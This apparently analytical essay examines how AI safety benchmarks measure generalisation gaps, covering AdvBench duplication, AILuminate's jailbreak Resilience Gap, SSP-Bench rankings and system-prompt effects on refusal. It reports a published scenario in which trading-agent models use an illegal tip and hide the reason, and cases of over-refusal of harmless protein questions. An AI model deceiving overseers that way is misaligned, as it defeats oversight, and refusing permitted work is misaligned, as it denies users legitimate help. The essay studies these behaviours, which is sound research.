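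Golchin and Wetter found that models refuse AdvBench and HarmBench prompts largely because of their overtly alarming wording. Rewording the prompts cannot show whether the models learned to do this from similarly blunt training prompts or whether blunt requests are just easy to recognise.

HarmBench is not easy for every model. In *Tulu 3*, Ministral 8B Instruct, a small chat model, refused only 27.8% of the misinformation requests and 42.3% of the cybercrime ones. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model refused at least 79.6% in each of the seven categories, even though its developers had removed test overlaps from the public datasets they trained on. Training on similar prompts probably explains part of the gap, but the two models differ in many other ways. A clean test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which had trained on blunt harmful requests. AdvBench prompts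 may well be easy, since even models older than the benchmark refused at least 92% of them.

### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

AdvBench also repeats requests across its 520 prompts. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition with an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the set reached a chosen threshold, and unique otherwise. A similarity of 1 means identical.

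At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set, and at 0.99 over 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a separate GSM8K sample.

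No threshold is standard. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, discards prompts at 0.85 or above, while Golchin and Wetter used 0.9 to select prompts for their tests. Some of the contrast with mathematics problems may also come from format, because AdvBench prompts are short commands that often begin alike. Format is unlikely to explain all of it, since the standard HarmBench prompts are also short commands but contain far fewer duplicates.

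Removing exact repeats does not solve the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combines 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks, including all of AdvBench, and keeps 1,946 after removing those that appear in more than one benchmark. At the 0.9 threshold, AdvBench alone would lose 313 prompts.

Near-duplicates make a baseline less precise, because a model that refuses one bomb-making request will probably refuse the next. For groups of m similar prompts each, the effective sample size is roughly

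n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of prompts and r is the correlation between a model's results on two prompts in the same group. AdvBench's 520 prompts form 207 groups at the 0.9 threshold, or about 2.5 prompts per group. If r is 0, all 520 count in full. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 296 independent prompts, and if r is 1, only 207. For a safe rate of 96%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.7 points with 520 independent prompts to 2.7 with 207. Real groups differ in size, which lowers the effective number further. In Golchin and Wetter's results, seven of the ten models scored between 97.6% and 100% on AdvBench, so the differences between them were small to begin with.

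Duplicates also give some requests more weight than others. A hypothetical model that fails only on the 24 bomb-making prompts scores 95.4% on the full set, while one that fails only on a single unrepeated prompt scores 99.8%. Both would score 99.8% if the 24 prompts counted as one request. The first model's lower baseline would make its generalisation gap look 4.4 points smaller because AdvBench repeats the request it fails on.

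### The Aithos experiment on a published scenario

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, found a case in which models did worse on a well-known text than on rewordings of it, although familiarity has so far seemed likely to raise the rate of safe responses. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) used a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in November 2023. A model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. It should refuse to trade on the tip, but in the original study GPT-4 often traded and then hid the reason.

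Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 variants with the same dilemma: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran the original and every variant 100 times on each model and recorded how often the model made the illegal trade. Their full article, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, reports several patterns:

- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade, whatever the wording.
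- Llama 2 did so more often as the prompt got longer, and the published text did not stand out from others of similar length.
- Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 did worst on the published text and variants of similar length.
- Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published text and at similar rates on variants close to it in length, but almost never on much shorter ones and rarely on much longer ones.
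- Llama 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs on the published text, the highest rate in the study, and in about 1% on much shorter variants.

Libert and Henselmans suggest that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 had been trained on the scenario and developed a blind spot around it. This is possible, because the original paper describes an AI agent making the trade rather than refusing it. Pretraining on a description of bad behaviour could have the opposite effect from safety training that pairs the same prompt with a refusal.

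The experiment does not establish this. The most striking contrast, 85% against 1%, is between texts of very different lengths, and the much shorter version may leave out details that push a model towards the trade. On variants of similar length, which are a fairer comparison, Qwen 3 did about as badly as on the published text. Llama 3.3 did somewhat better on average, but its results varied widely between variants. The article also contradicts itself on Llama 3.3's results on much longer variants, reporting near-perfect refusal in one passage and high violation rates in another.

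In an earlier Aithos test, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) changed only the name of the trading company and ran each version 300 times. According to their full post, Llama 3.3 made the trade in 77.3% of runs with the original name, 43.0% with "Meridian Partners" and 88.3% with "Phoenix Asset Management". One unpublished variant thus produced the trade more often than the famous text. Rates were still generally higher on the original, which they suggested may be because rewording removed cues that steer models towards the trade, or because later models learned to imitate the published behaviour.

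Nobody outside the companies knows whether the scenario was in the training data. Scheurer and colleagues had included a canary string, a marker used to ask developers to leave a text out of training. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst on wordings close to the published text, although its training data should predate publication, so a model can show this pattern without having trained on the scenario. Selection alone may produce the pattern, since researchers publish scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, and rewording such a scenario tends to weaken it.

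An evaluator cannot assume that a model will have a high safe rate on a well-known prompt. Llama 3.3's baseline safe rate would be below 15% with the published scenario and about 99% with the much shorter variants, while Claude Sonnet 4's would be 100% with either. Using the published scenario instead of the variants would therefore shrink Llama 3.3's gap by more than 80 points and leave Claude's unchanged.

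## AILuminate: one public prompt set as the baseline for 39 models

In October 2025 MLCommons, a nonprofit AI consortium, measured a generalisation gap in 39 language models. Its baseline was 1,200 public prompts from AILuminate, its own safety benchmark, and its OOD test used altered versions of the same prompts. Both tests used the same underlying requests and the same judge, unlike a comparison between an AdvBench baseline and an OOD score from another paper.

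### The benchmark and its grades

AILuminate v1.0 came out in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). It tests chatbots with single prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, finance and elections. Each language has a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, with 1,000 per category. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, supplied mainly by three contractors, and keeps the official set hidden so that developers cannot tune their models to it (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

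MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only 10% are openly available and the rest must be requested. That 10%, the 1,200-prompt demo set, later became the baseline.

An AI evaluator marks each answer as violating or non-violating. MLCommons then divides the model's share of violating answers, S, by that of a reference model:

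S* = S / S_ref

For v1.0, MLCommons took the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and used the worse of their scores as the reference. For the 2025 test, it used one small open-weight model. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that about 15.4% of the reference model's answers were violating.

| Grade | Violating answers relative to the reference | Cut-offs in the 2025 test |
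|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 0.5 times | up to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | above 46.3% |

A model's grade can therefore fall without any change in its answers, if MLCommons adopts a safer reference.

### The Resilience Gap

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) calls its generalisation gap the Resilience Gap, which is the safe rate on the original prompts minus the safe rate on jailbreak versions of them. Each original prompt has several jailbreak versions, which count equally and which MLCommons does not publish. One evaluator judged all the answers, and in both tests it saw the original prompt next to the answer. Goel and colleagues rescored the baseline with this evaluator instead of reusing the v1.0 scores,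 which came from a different evaluator.

All 39 models are open-weight, and MLCommons withheld their names, as it does for any benchmark still in development. Goel and colleagues started from the 100 highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard, prioritized the easiest to run, and skipped any that failed, so the averages come from a convenience sample.

The average safe rate fell from 79.89% on the original prompts to 60.07% on the altered ones. No model did better on the altered prompts, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade, 29 by one step and six by two. The table shows six of the 12 categories. Its last column is the drop divided by the original safe rate.

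| Hazard category | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) | Share of safe rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.90 | 63.19 | 25.71 | 28.9% |
| Defamation | 81.77 | 58.50 | 23.27 | 28.5% |
| Privacy | 85.15 | 63.81 | 21.34 | 25.1% |
| Violent crimes | 75.18 | 55.85 | 19.33 | 25.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92 | 58.67 | 15.25 | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 59.28 | 52.87 | 6.41 | 10.8% |
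| All 12 categories | 79.89 | 60.07 | 19.81 | 24.8% |

### How a low baseline shrinks the gap

Sexual content has the smallest drop by far, but it also has the lowest safe rate in both columns. The evaluator marked about 41% of answers to the original prompts as violating, so the safe rate could fall by at most 59.28 points, compared with 88.90 for hate. If the safe rate for sexual content had fallen by the same proportion as the rate for all 12 categories together, it would have dropped by 14.7 points. The actual drop is 13 points smaller than the average, and the low baseline can explain about 5 of those points. Perhaps the rest arises because the sexual requests that models still refuse in plain form are the most clear-cut ones, which they also refuse when altered.

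The pattern holds across all 12 categories, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the original safe rate and the drop, or 0.75 without sexual content. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the drop is calculated from the original safe rate. But safe rates also vary much less between categories on altered prompts, with a range of 13 points against almost 30 for the originals. Defamation and suicide have safe rates within 0.2 points of each other on altered prompts, yet their gaps differ by 8 points. The suicide gap is smaller because the models did worse on the original prompts, but someone who read only the gaps would conclude that safe behaviour carries over better for suicide. A ranking of models by Resilience Gap would favour models with poor baselines in the same way.

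### Ordinary use and training data

Goel and colleagues present the baseline as a model's behaviour with "a näıve, non-adversarial user". They do not claim that the prompts resemble anyone's safety training data. Ordinary use is a sensible starting point for a company deciding whether to deploy a chatbot, because the gap estimates how much worse the chatbot will behave under attack. The gap does not show how far safety training carries over to new prompts, because a safe rate of 79.89% on the original prompts may already be far below the rate on the training prompts.

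The prompts also don't fully represent ordinary use. Contractors wrote them for particular hazards, and none come from recorded conversations with real users. The practice set covers users who ask outright for something harmful and users who know a little about AI safety and add a misleading context, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The suppliers had to divide their prompts evenly between the two, so the demo set probably contains many of the second kind. These prompts are already mild attempts at evasion, which may lower the baseline and narrow the gap.

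When each prompt is paired with altered versions of itself, both sides ask for the same thing, so harder topics in the OOD test cannot explain the drop in the safe rate. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model's safe rate falls from 80% to 60% on 1,200 pairs, with 25% of the pairs changing from safe to unsafe and 5% changing the other way. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 2.9 points, compared with about 3.6 for two unrelated sets of 1,200 prompts. The counts of changes in each direction are also useful, because the same gap could come from 20% of pairs getting worse and none getting better.

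Models may be more familiar with the original prompts than with the altered versions, even though the two are paired. Any developer can collect the originals, which are on GitHub under an open licence, but the altered versions are unpublished. If a model scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the altered prompts, training it on the originals might raise those scores to 95% and 63%. Training on a public benchmark usually makes a model look better, but here the model would look worse despite being safer on both tests, because the gap between its scores would grow from 20 points to 32.

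MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. It also offers an offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment", so a developer can keep adjusting its safety training until the practice score improves, without training on the prompts themselves. MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that will include practice tests to guide tuning.

### Evaluator error in a difference of two scores

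Goel and colleagues tested five candidate evaluators on 921 items with known correct labels, using altered prompts. The one they chose had a "false non-violating" rate of 17.1% and a "false violating" rate of 29.7%. The first rate appears to be a percentage of the violating answers, because Ghosh and colleagues define its equivalent as how often an evaluator passes a violating answer.

The chosen evaluator wrongly passes 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flags 29.7% of safe ones. The other candidates' results support this reading of the error rates. One candidate had rates of 84.8% for wrong passes and 1.3% for wrong flags, and another had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all the answers, at least 84.8% of the answers would be violating and at least 75.9% would be safe, which is impossible. If they were shares of each evaluator's safe and violating verdicts, the first candidate's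 rates would require at least 84.8% of the answers to be violating and the second's would require at most 24.1%, which is also impossible for the same set of answers.

Let s be a model's true safe rate, a the share of violating answers that the evaluator passes, and b the share of safe answers that it flags. The measured safe rate is

m = a + (1 − a − b)s

If a and b were the same in both tests, a would cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

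measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

With a = 0.171 and b = 0.297, every measured gap would be 0.532 times the true one, but the ranking of models would still be correct.

However, the error rates cannot be the same in both tests. If the evaluator flagged 29.7% of safe answers to the original prompts, even a perfectly safe model would score only 70.3% on them, but the average score was 79.89%. The evaluator must therefore wrongly flag fewer answers to the original prompts, at most about 20% on average and 11% for hate.

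If the evaluator's error rates differ between the two tests, the results can show a gap where none exists. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of prompts safely in both tests. If the evaluator wrongly flags 10% of its safe answers to the original prompts and 29.7% of those to the altered prompts, and passes 17.1% of violating answers in both, the measured safe rates are 82.7% and 65.0%, a gap of almost 18 points.

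The same formula can correct the published averages. If the stated error rates apply to the altered prompts, the measured safe rate of 60.07% corresponds to a true rate of 80.8%. The true gap between the original and altered prompts then depends on how many safe answers to the originals the evaluator wrongly flags. The table holds the share of violating answers that the evaluator passes at 17.1%.

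| Safe answers to originals wrongly flagged | True safe rate on originals | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | −0.2 |
| 10% | 86.1% | 5.4 |
| 15% | 92.5% | 11.7 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 19.1 |

Part of the 19.81-point drop is probably real. Some kinds of alteration lowered safe rates much more than others, which would not happen if the evaluator simply flagged more answers whenever a prompt was altered. But without error rates for the original prompts, nobody can say how much of the drop is real.

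The evaluator's error rate may also differ between models. Three models were graded Very Good on the original prompts, and the published grade changes imply that two of them were graded Good on the altered prompts. That grade means the evaluator flagged at most 23.1% of their answers. At the error rate measured on the 921 items, it would have flagged 29.7% even if every answer was safe. Either the evaluator makes fewer mistakes on these models or the 921 items overstate its error rate. If it wrongly flags some models' answers more often than others', it can change the order of models ranked by gap.

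MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* says that using one evaluator gives "a strict, apples-to-apples comparison", but the evaluator's accuracy can still differ between the two tests. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator is not accurate enough for a v1.0 release, and they rely on grading against a reference model to compensate for noise. That grading cannot correct errors that are more common in one test, because both tests use the same cut-offs. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers from each test would show how much the errors differ.

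### What the hidden prompts could add

Comparing a model's scores on the public set and the hidden official set could show whether exposure to the public prompts has raised its baseline. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a model should score about the same on both. For a model with a safe rate of 80%, the difference due to chance would usually be at most 2.4 points between the 1,200 demo prompts and the 12,000 hidden ones, or 1 point between the full sets. A public score well above the hidden one would suggest that the developer had trained on the public prompts or tuned the model to them.

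Equal scores would be less informative. They would suggest that the model gained nothing specific from the public prompts, but its actual safety training data could still resemble AILuminate or not. If a developer trained on the practice set, the hidden set would be strictly in-distribution for that part of the model's training.

MLCommons has not published the scores needed for this comparison. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists hidden-set grades for 15 named systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Very Good), GPT-4o (Good) and OLMo 7B (Poor), without their practice scores. Grades alone are too coarse, since under the 2025 cut-offs, two models graded Good could differ by 15 points. A score can also depend on more than training. On this list, Mistral Large earned a Fair by itself and a Good with a filter on its output, and a closed model may have such a filter that outsiders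 cannot switch off.

Outsiders can run the demo prompts on any named model, but they have to use another evaluator, such as the open model Llama Guard, because MLCommons keeps its own evaluator private. A difference from the official score could therefore come from the evaluator. MLCommons lets developers run a practice test with the private evaluator but does not allow them to publish the results under its name.

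Hidden prompts may not stay hidden either, because testing a commercial model means sending it the prompts, which the provider can log. Truong, Wang and colleagues make this point in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* and recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. MLCommons does roughly this with the official set, and it also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

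No version of the Resilience Gap that names models has appeared yet. MLCommons planned a v1.0 with public, named leaderboards for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the v0.5 draft with anonymous results. The demo prompts may no longer be a useful baseline for the strongest models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts from AILuminate drew unsafe answers only 3.84% of the time across 31 frontier models.

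## SSP-Bench: how named models rank on old and new prompts

MLCommons withheld the names of its 39 models, so readers can't tell from its results how a different baseline would have changed a particular model's rank. SSP-Bench, a Qatar Computing Research Institute benchmark covering safety, over-refusal, hallucination and privacy, makes this possible. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) ran 24 named models on newly generated prompts and compared the results with the same models' scores on an older leaderboard. For safety, the old and new rankings were unrelated.

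Eight of the 24 models are closed. The rest have open weights, including six Gemma models from Google and five Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba. Several labels refer to smaller models than a reader might expect: "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" and "Claude-3.5" are the Haiku models, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. "GPT-120B" is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

### Generating and selecting the new prompts

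The safety prompts start from existing red-teaming prompts and from AIAAIC, a public database of incidents involving AI. For each category of harm, a language model receives a few examples from both and writes new requests on the same theme. The published instructions specify one to three sentences, phrased directly and without role play. Other prompts are "mutations", which change the surface form of a request but keep its harmful intent. The final safety set has 830 new requests and 938 mutations.

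Every candidate prompt must pass three checks. The first uses fixed rules to confirm that the prompt still belongs to the safety domain, the second confirms that the source material supports its label, and the third has a language model rate the prompt's quality. Two people also labelled 200 of the final safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline. They agreed on 93.5%, or 97.5% if borderline prompts count as ones to refuse.

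Difficulty enters the process twice. Three small open models answer each candidate as it is generated, and if they do too well, the next round aims for harder prompts. Eight rounds produced 4,656 safety candidates. A larger group of open models then answered all of them, and an algorithm picked the final 1,768 by four measures:

- difficulty, the share of models that fail on the prompt
- separability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle the prompt safely
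- novelty, the distance in meaning from the old leaderboard's prompts
- diversity, the distance in meaning from the other selected prompts

Separability has the largest weight. It peaks at 0.25, when half the models succeed, and falls to zero when they all succeed or all fail. The selection used none of the 24 models in the final comparison.

The new prompts spread the models more widely, with safe rates from 51.7% to 99.4%, compared with 85.2% to 99.3% on the old prompts. When Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times, the safety rankings agreed with an average tau of about 0.93, so random variation in the new prompts cannot explain why the new ranking differs from the old one.

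### How far the two safety rankings disagree

The old scores come from aiXamine, a leaderboard from the same institute. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes 46 tests in nine groups. Each group's score is the plain average of its tests. The leaderboard tests models as deployed, with the providers' content filters left on.

Before settling on aiXamine, Deniz and colleagues compared it with HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. On the 14 models they share, the rankings agreed well in all four areas, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings, also from −1 to 1) of 0.72 to 0.84. Some agreement on safety was expected, because both leaderboards use Anthropic's public red-teaming prompts and a set of simple safety tests.

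SSP-Bench's safety ranking showed almost no correlation with aiXamine's (tau = −0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.394 to 0.360). The rankings agreed more on hallucination (tau = 0.567) and over-refusal (tau = 0.649). Five widely used models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) had old safety scores above 93% but safe rates of 70% or less on the new prompts.

The near-zero figure depends a lot on which models are compared. It appears to come from 20 of the 24, because the published ranks give exactly −0.016 when the four Gemma 3 models are excluded. All 24 give −0.10, and the 14 in the paper's main table give 0.14. The five Qwen 3.5 models affect the result most. They hold the last five places on the old leaderboard and places three to seven on the new one. Without them, tau for the remaining 15 models is 0.47, a moderate agreement, so much of what needs explaining is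 why aiXamine ranks the Qwen models last.

### Construct mixing

aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests. Seven of them check whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers them safely. The other two pass the model's output through a content-moderation classifier, either OpenAI's or Google's Perspective API, which looks for harmful language. Deniz and colleagues call the averaging of such different qualities "construct mixing", a construct being whatever a test is meant to measure.

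All seven refusal tests correlate positively with the new safety ranking, with tau between 0.185 and 0.658. The two moderation tests have negative correlations, −0.164 and −0.233, although neither is distinguishable from zero. It may seem odd that two weakly related tests out of nine can cancel the other seven. They can because a test's influence on an average depends on how much its scores vary as well as on how many tests there are. Suppose two hypothetical models have these scores:

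| | Average of 7 refusal tests | Average of 2 moderation tests | Average of all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 60 | 90.3 |
| Model B | 94 | 95 | 94.2 |

Model A leads Model B by 5 points on each of the seven tests of refusing harmful requests but trails by 35 points on each of the two moderation tests, so B's average across all nine is almost 4 points higher. When nearly all models do well on the refusal tests, the moderation tests can decide the ranking.

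Something similar happened to the Qwen models, which scored about 42% on the OpenAI moderation test, according to Deniz and colleagues. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score, an average of nine tests, is 85.6%, but it would be about 91% without the moderation test. That one test lowered the model's score by more than 5 points, while the other 13 models in the main table are all within 7.1 points of each other.

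It is less clear why Qwen did so badly on moderation. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models which refuse a lot produce little output for the classifiers to score, but a refusal normally contains nothing harmful, so it ought to pass. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers may have flagged visible reasoning about harmful requests. In the privacy tests, the Qwen 3.5 models often printed their reasoning before the final answer, including personal details that the answer left out. The paper does not test this explanation.

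When Deniz and colleagues averaged only the seven refusal tests, tau with the new ranking rose to 0.670, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841. For the two kinds of new prompt taken separately, tau was 0.732 and 0.735. In both subsets the moderation average had almost no correlation with the new ranking, which suggests that moderation measures something unrelated to refusal rather than its opposite. At a tau of 0.670, the two rankings still put about one pair of models in six in the opposite order.

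### The check on HELM Safety

Deniz and colleagues repeated the comparison with HELM Safety, using ten models it shares with SSP-Bench, to find out whether the problem was specific to aiXamine. Besides refusal tests, HELM's average includes BBQ, a test of social bias, and XSTest, which they treat as a measure of over-refusal.

| Old score | Tau with the new safety ranking |
|---|---|
| HELM Safety, published average | 0.600 |
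| HELM Safety, refusal average | 0.511 |
| aiXamine, all nine tests | 0.467 |
| HarmBench alone, from HELM | 0.644 |
| BBQ alone, from HELM | 0.067 |
| XSTest alone, from HELM | −0.511 |

Deniz and colleagues conclude that construct mixing is a general property of older safety leaderboards. The XSTest result supports this conclusion, since a model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging the two scores combines measures that move in opposite directions. The rest of the table supports it less well. HELM's mixed average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than its refusal average did, although the difference is only two of the 45 pairs of models. aiXamine's full average, including moderation tests, reached 0.467 on these ten models, none of which is a Qwen model.

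Mixing in another quality therefore distorts a ranking badly only when models differ greatly on that quality. The comparison is also mismatched, because the HELM scores are for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while SSP-Bench lists Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the versions tested.

### The gap for 14 named models

Deniz and colleagues report scores on the old and new prompts for 14 models in their main table, but they do not calculate a generalisation gap. In the table below, the old prompts are the proxy baseline and the new prompts are the OOD test. The last column ranks the models by new score alone, which is the same ranking a constant baseline gives.

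| Model | Old (%) | New (%) | Gap (points) | Place by gap | Place with a constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.1 | −13.5 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 96.9 | −1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-120B | 98.2 | 99.4 | −1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.3 | 93.8 | −0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 85.5 | 6.7 | 7 | 8 |
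| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 12.3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3 | 80.0 | 17.3 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 69.9 | 27.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 97.0 | 68.6 | 28.4 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1 | 55.5 | 37.6 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 | 42.1 | 14 | 14 |

Replacing the old scores with a constant moves Qwen3.5-27B from first to third and Claude-3.5 from fifth to second. It reverses only six of the 91 pairs of models, so tau between the two rankings is 0.87, and the last six places stay the same. The old and new scores are nearly unrelated, but the new scores vary much more, so most differences between models on the new prompts are too large for the change of baseline to reverse.

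The top models, GPT-120B, Claude-3.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, gave only about 11, 12 and 16 unsafe answers to the 1,768 new prompts, so almost any difference in the baseline is enough to reorder them. Qwen ranks first by gap entirely because of its low score on the old prompts, which the moderation tests had pulled down. A large negative gap like this suggests that the baseline may be measuring something other than what the OOD test measures.

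A refusal-only baseline would be a better match. Deniz and colleagues do not publish that average for each model, but the full average sets limits on it. If A is the full average, R the refusal average and M the sum of the two moderation scores, then

7R + M = 9A

and since M cannot exceed 200, R must lie between (9A − 200)/7 and 100. For Claude-3.5 this gives a gap between −0.2 and 0.7, and for GPT-5 between −2.6 and 3.1. For Qwen3.5-27B, taking its OpenAI moderation score as 42%, the gap lies between −9.3 and 0.9. Any of the five models that now lead could come first. GPT-4o's gap would still be at least 28.5 points and Gemini 3's at least 35.6, so both would stay far behind those five.

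### Novelty, difficulty and the judge

Deniz and colleagues want the old and new prompts to cover the same domain, and they do not describe the old ones as in-distribution or the new ones as out-of-distribution. Nothing in the paper shows that either set resembles a developer's safety training data. The new prompts differ from the old ones in meaning because they were selected partly for novelty, but they were also selected for difficulty and separability. GPT-4o's drop of 29.3 points could therefore mean that its safety training carries over poorly to new prompts, or that the new prompts are harder for reasons unrelated to their novelty.

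In one robustness test, Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small models that guided generation with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The final ranking hardly changed, with a tau of 0.928. This supports the ranking, but both versions still searched for prompts that separate models, so a random sample of the candidates would give a fairer estimate of the gap. Deniz and colleagues did draw such samples, and 85% of model pairs differed by more than one point on them, compared with 94% on the selected set. They did not report each model's safe rate on the random samples. Old prompts matched to the new ones in difficulty would give an even fairer estimate.

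The judge also changed between the two sets. aiXamine uses several judges, including four versions of Llama Guard and the two moderation services, while SSP-Bench relies mainly on an OpenAI safety classifier. As a check, Deniz and colleagues rescored the new answers with Llama Guard 4. It marked 96.0% of answers safe on average, against 75.1% for the main judge, partly because its policy has no category for some of the harms, such as manipulation. The two judges still ranked the models in similar order, with a tau of 0.865, and Deniz and colleagues conclude that their rankings do not depend on the judge.

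That conclusion does not hold for rankings by gap. Both judges' scores are available for 13 of the 14 models in the table above. With the main judge's scores from this check, Gemini 3 has a gap of 40.7 points and ranks ninth of the 13. With Llama Guard 4's scores, its gap is −1.4 points and it ranks fifth, just ahead of Claude-3.5. Llama Guard 4 is the more lenient judge, and its scores on the new prompts are closer together, so the unchanged old scores have more influence on the order.

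The check also raises doubts about the main table. For several models, the main judge's safe rates differ widely between the main table and the judge comparison, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-4o's rate is 68.0% in the main table and 42.0% in the comparison, and Gemma-3-27B's is 85.5% and 13.5%. With the comparison's scores, Gemma-3-27B would fall from seventh to last in the ranking by gap. The leading models' scores barely differ between the two, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the middle.

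A model with a small gap can also over-refuse. Claude-3.5 has a gap of zero, but it declined 32.2% of SSP-Bench's new harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B declined 16.1% and Gemini 3 declined none. Across models, the Spearman correlation between safe rates and over-refusal on the new prompts was 0.836.

### Filters and system prompts

*AIR-BENCH Live*, another 2026 benchmark, avoids the change of judge by using the same model and scale to score its new prompts and those of the 2024 version. A gap calculated from its results can still be hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly on both sets, so its gap is zero, but on the new set the provider's moderation system blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored perfectly on the new set for the same reason. These scores describe a product that a customer can buy, which may be all a customer needs, but they don't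 show whether the model's own safety training generalises.

The system prompt, the instructions an application gives a model before the user's first message, can matter just as much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse questions about designing proteins. Its main panel has 18 leading models and one older open model for comparison. The 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin. Under one neutral system prompt, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

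They then tried four other system prompts on five of the models, with 36 of the questions and five attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals.

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Mistral Large 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral research assistant | 97.2 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| None | 94.4 | 80.6 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
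| Senior researcher, mindful of dual-use risks | 97.2 | 83.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User is an accredited researcher | 100.0 | 87.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuse when in doubt | 100.0 | 80.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first under every prompt. Amazon Nova Pro never refused under three of the four alternative prompts, but rose to second place, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the fourth told it to refuse if in doubt. Weidener and colleagues' conclusion that the middle of the ranking reshuffles while the extremes hold is therefore true only of the top. The test included only five models, so it cannot show how the other 14 would move.

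Nova Pro refused more often, but not more selectively. It refused 156 of 180 attempts, and only 120 of the 180 involved a pathogen or dual-use target. It therefore refused at least 36 of the 60 attempts that asked about harmless human proteins.

The Claude models' rates hardly changed, probably because Anthropic's API filtered most of the questions they refused before the system prompt could have much effect. Both models refused every pathogen and dual-use question under all five system prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute their results to the provider's whole service rather than to the model's weights alone.

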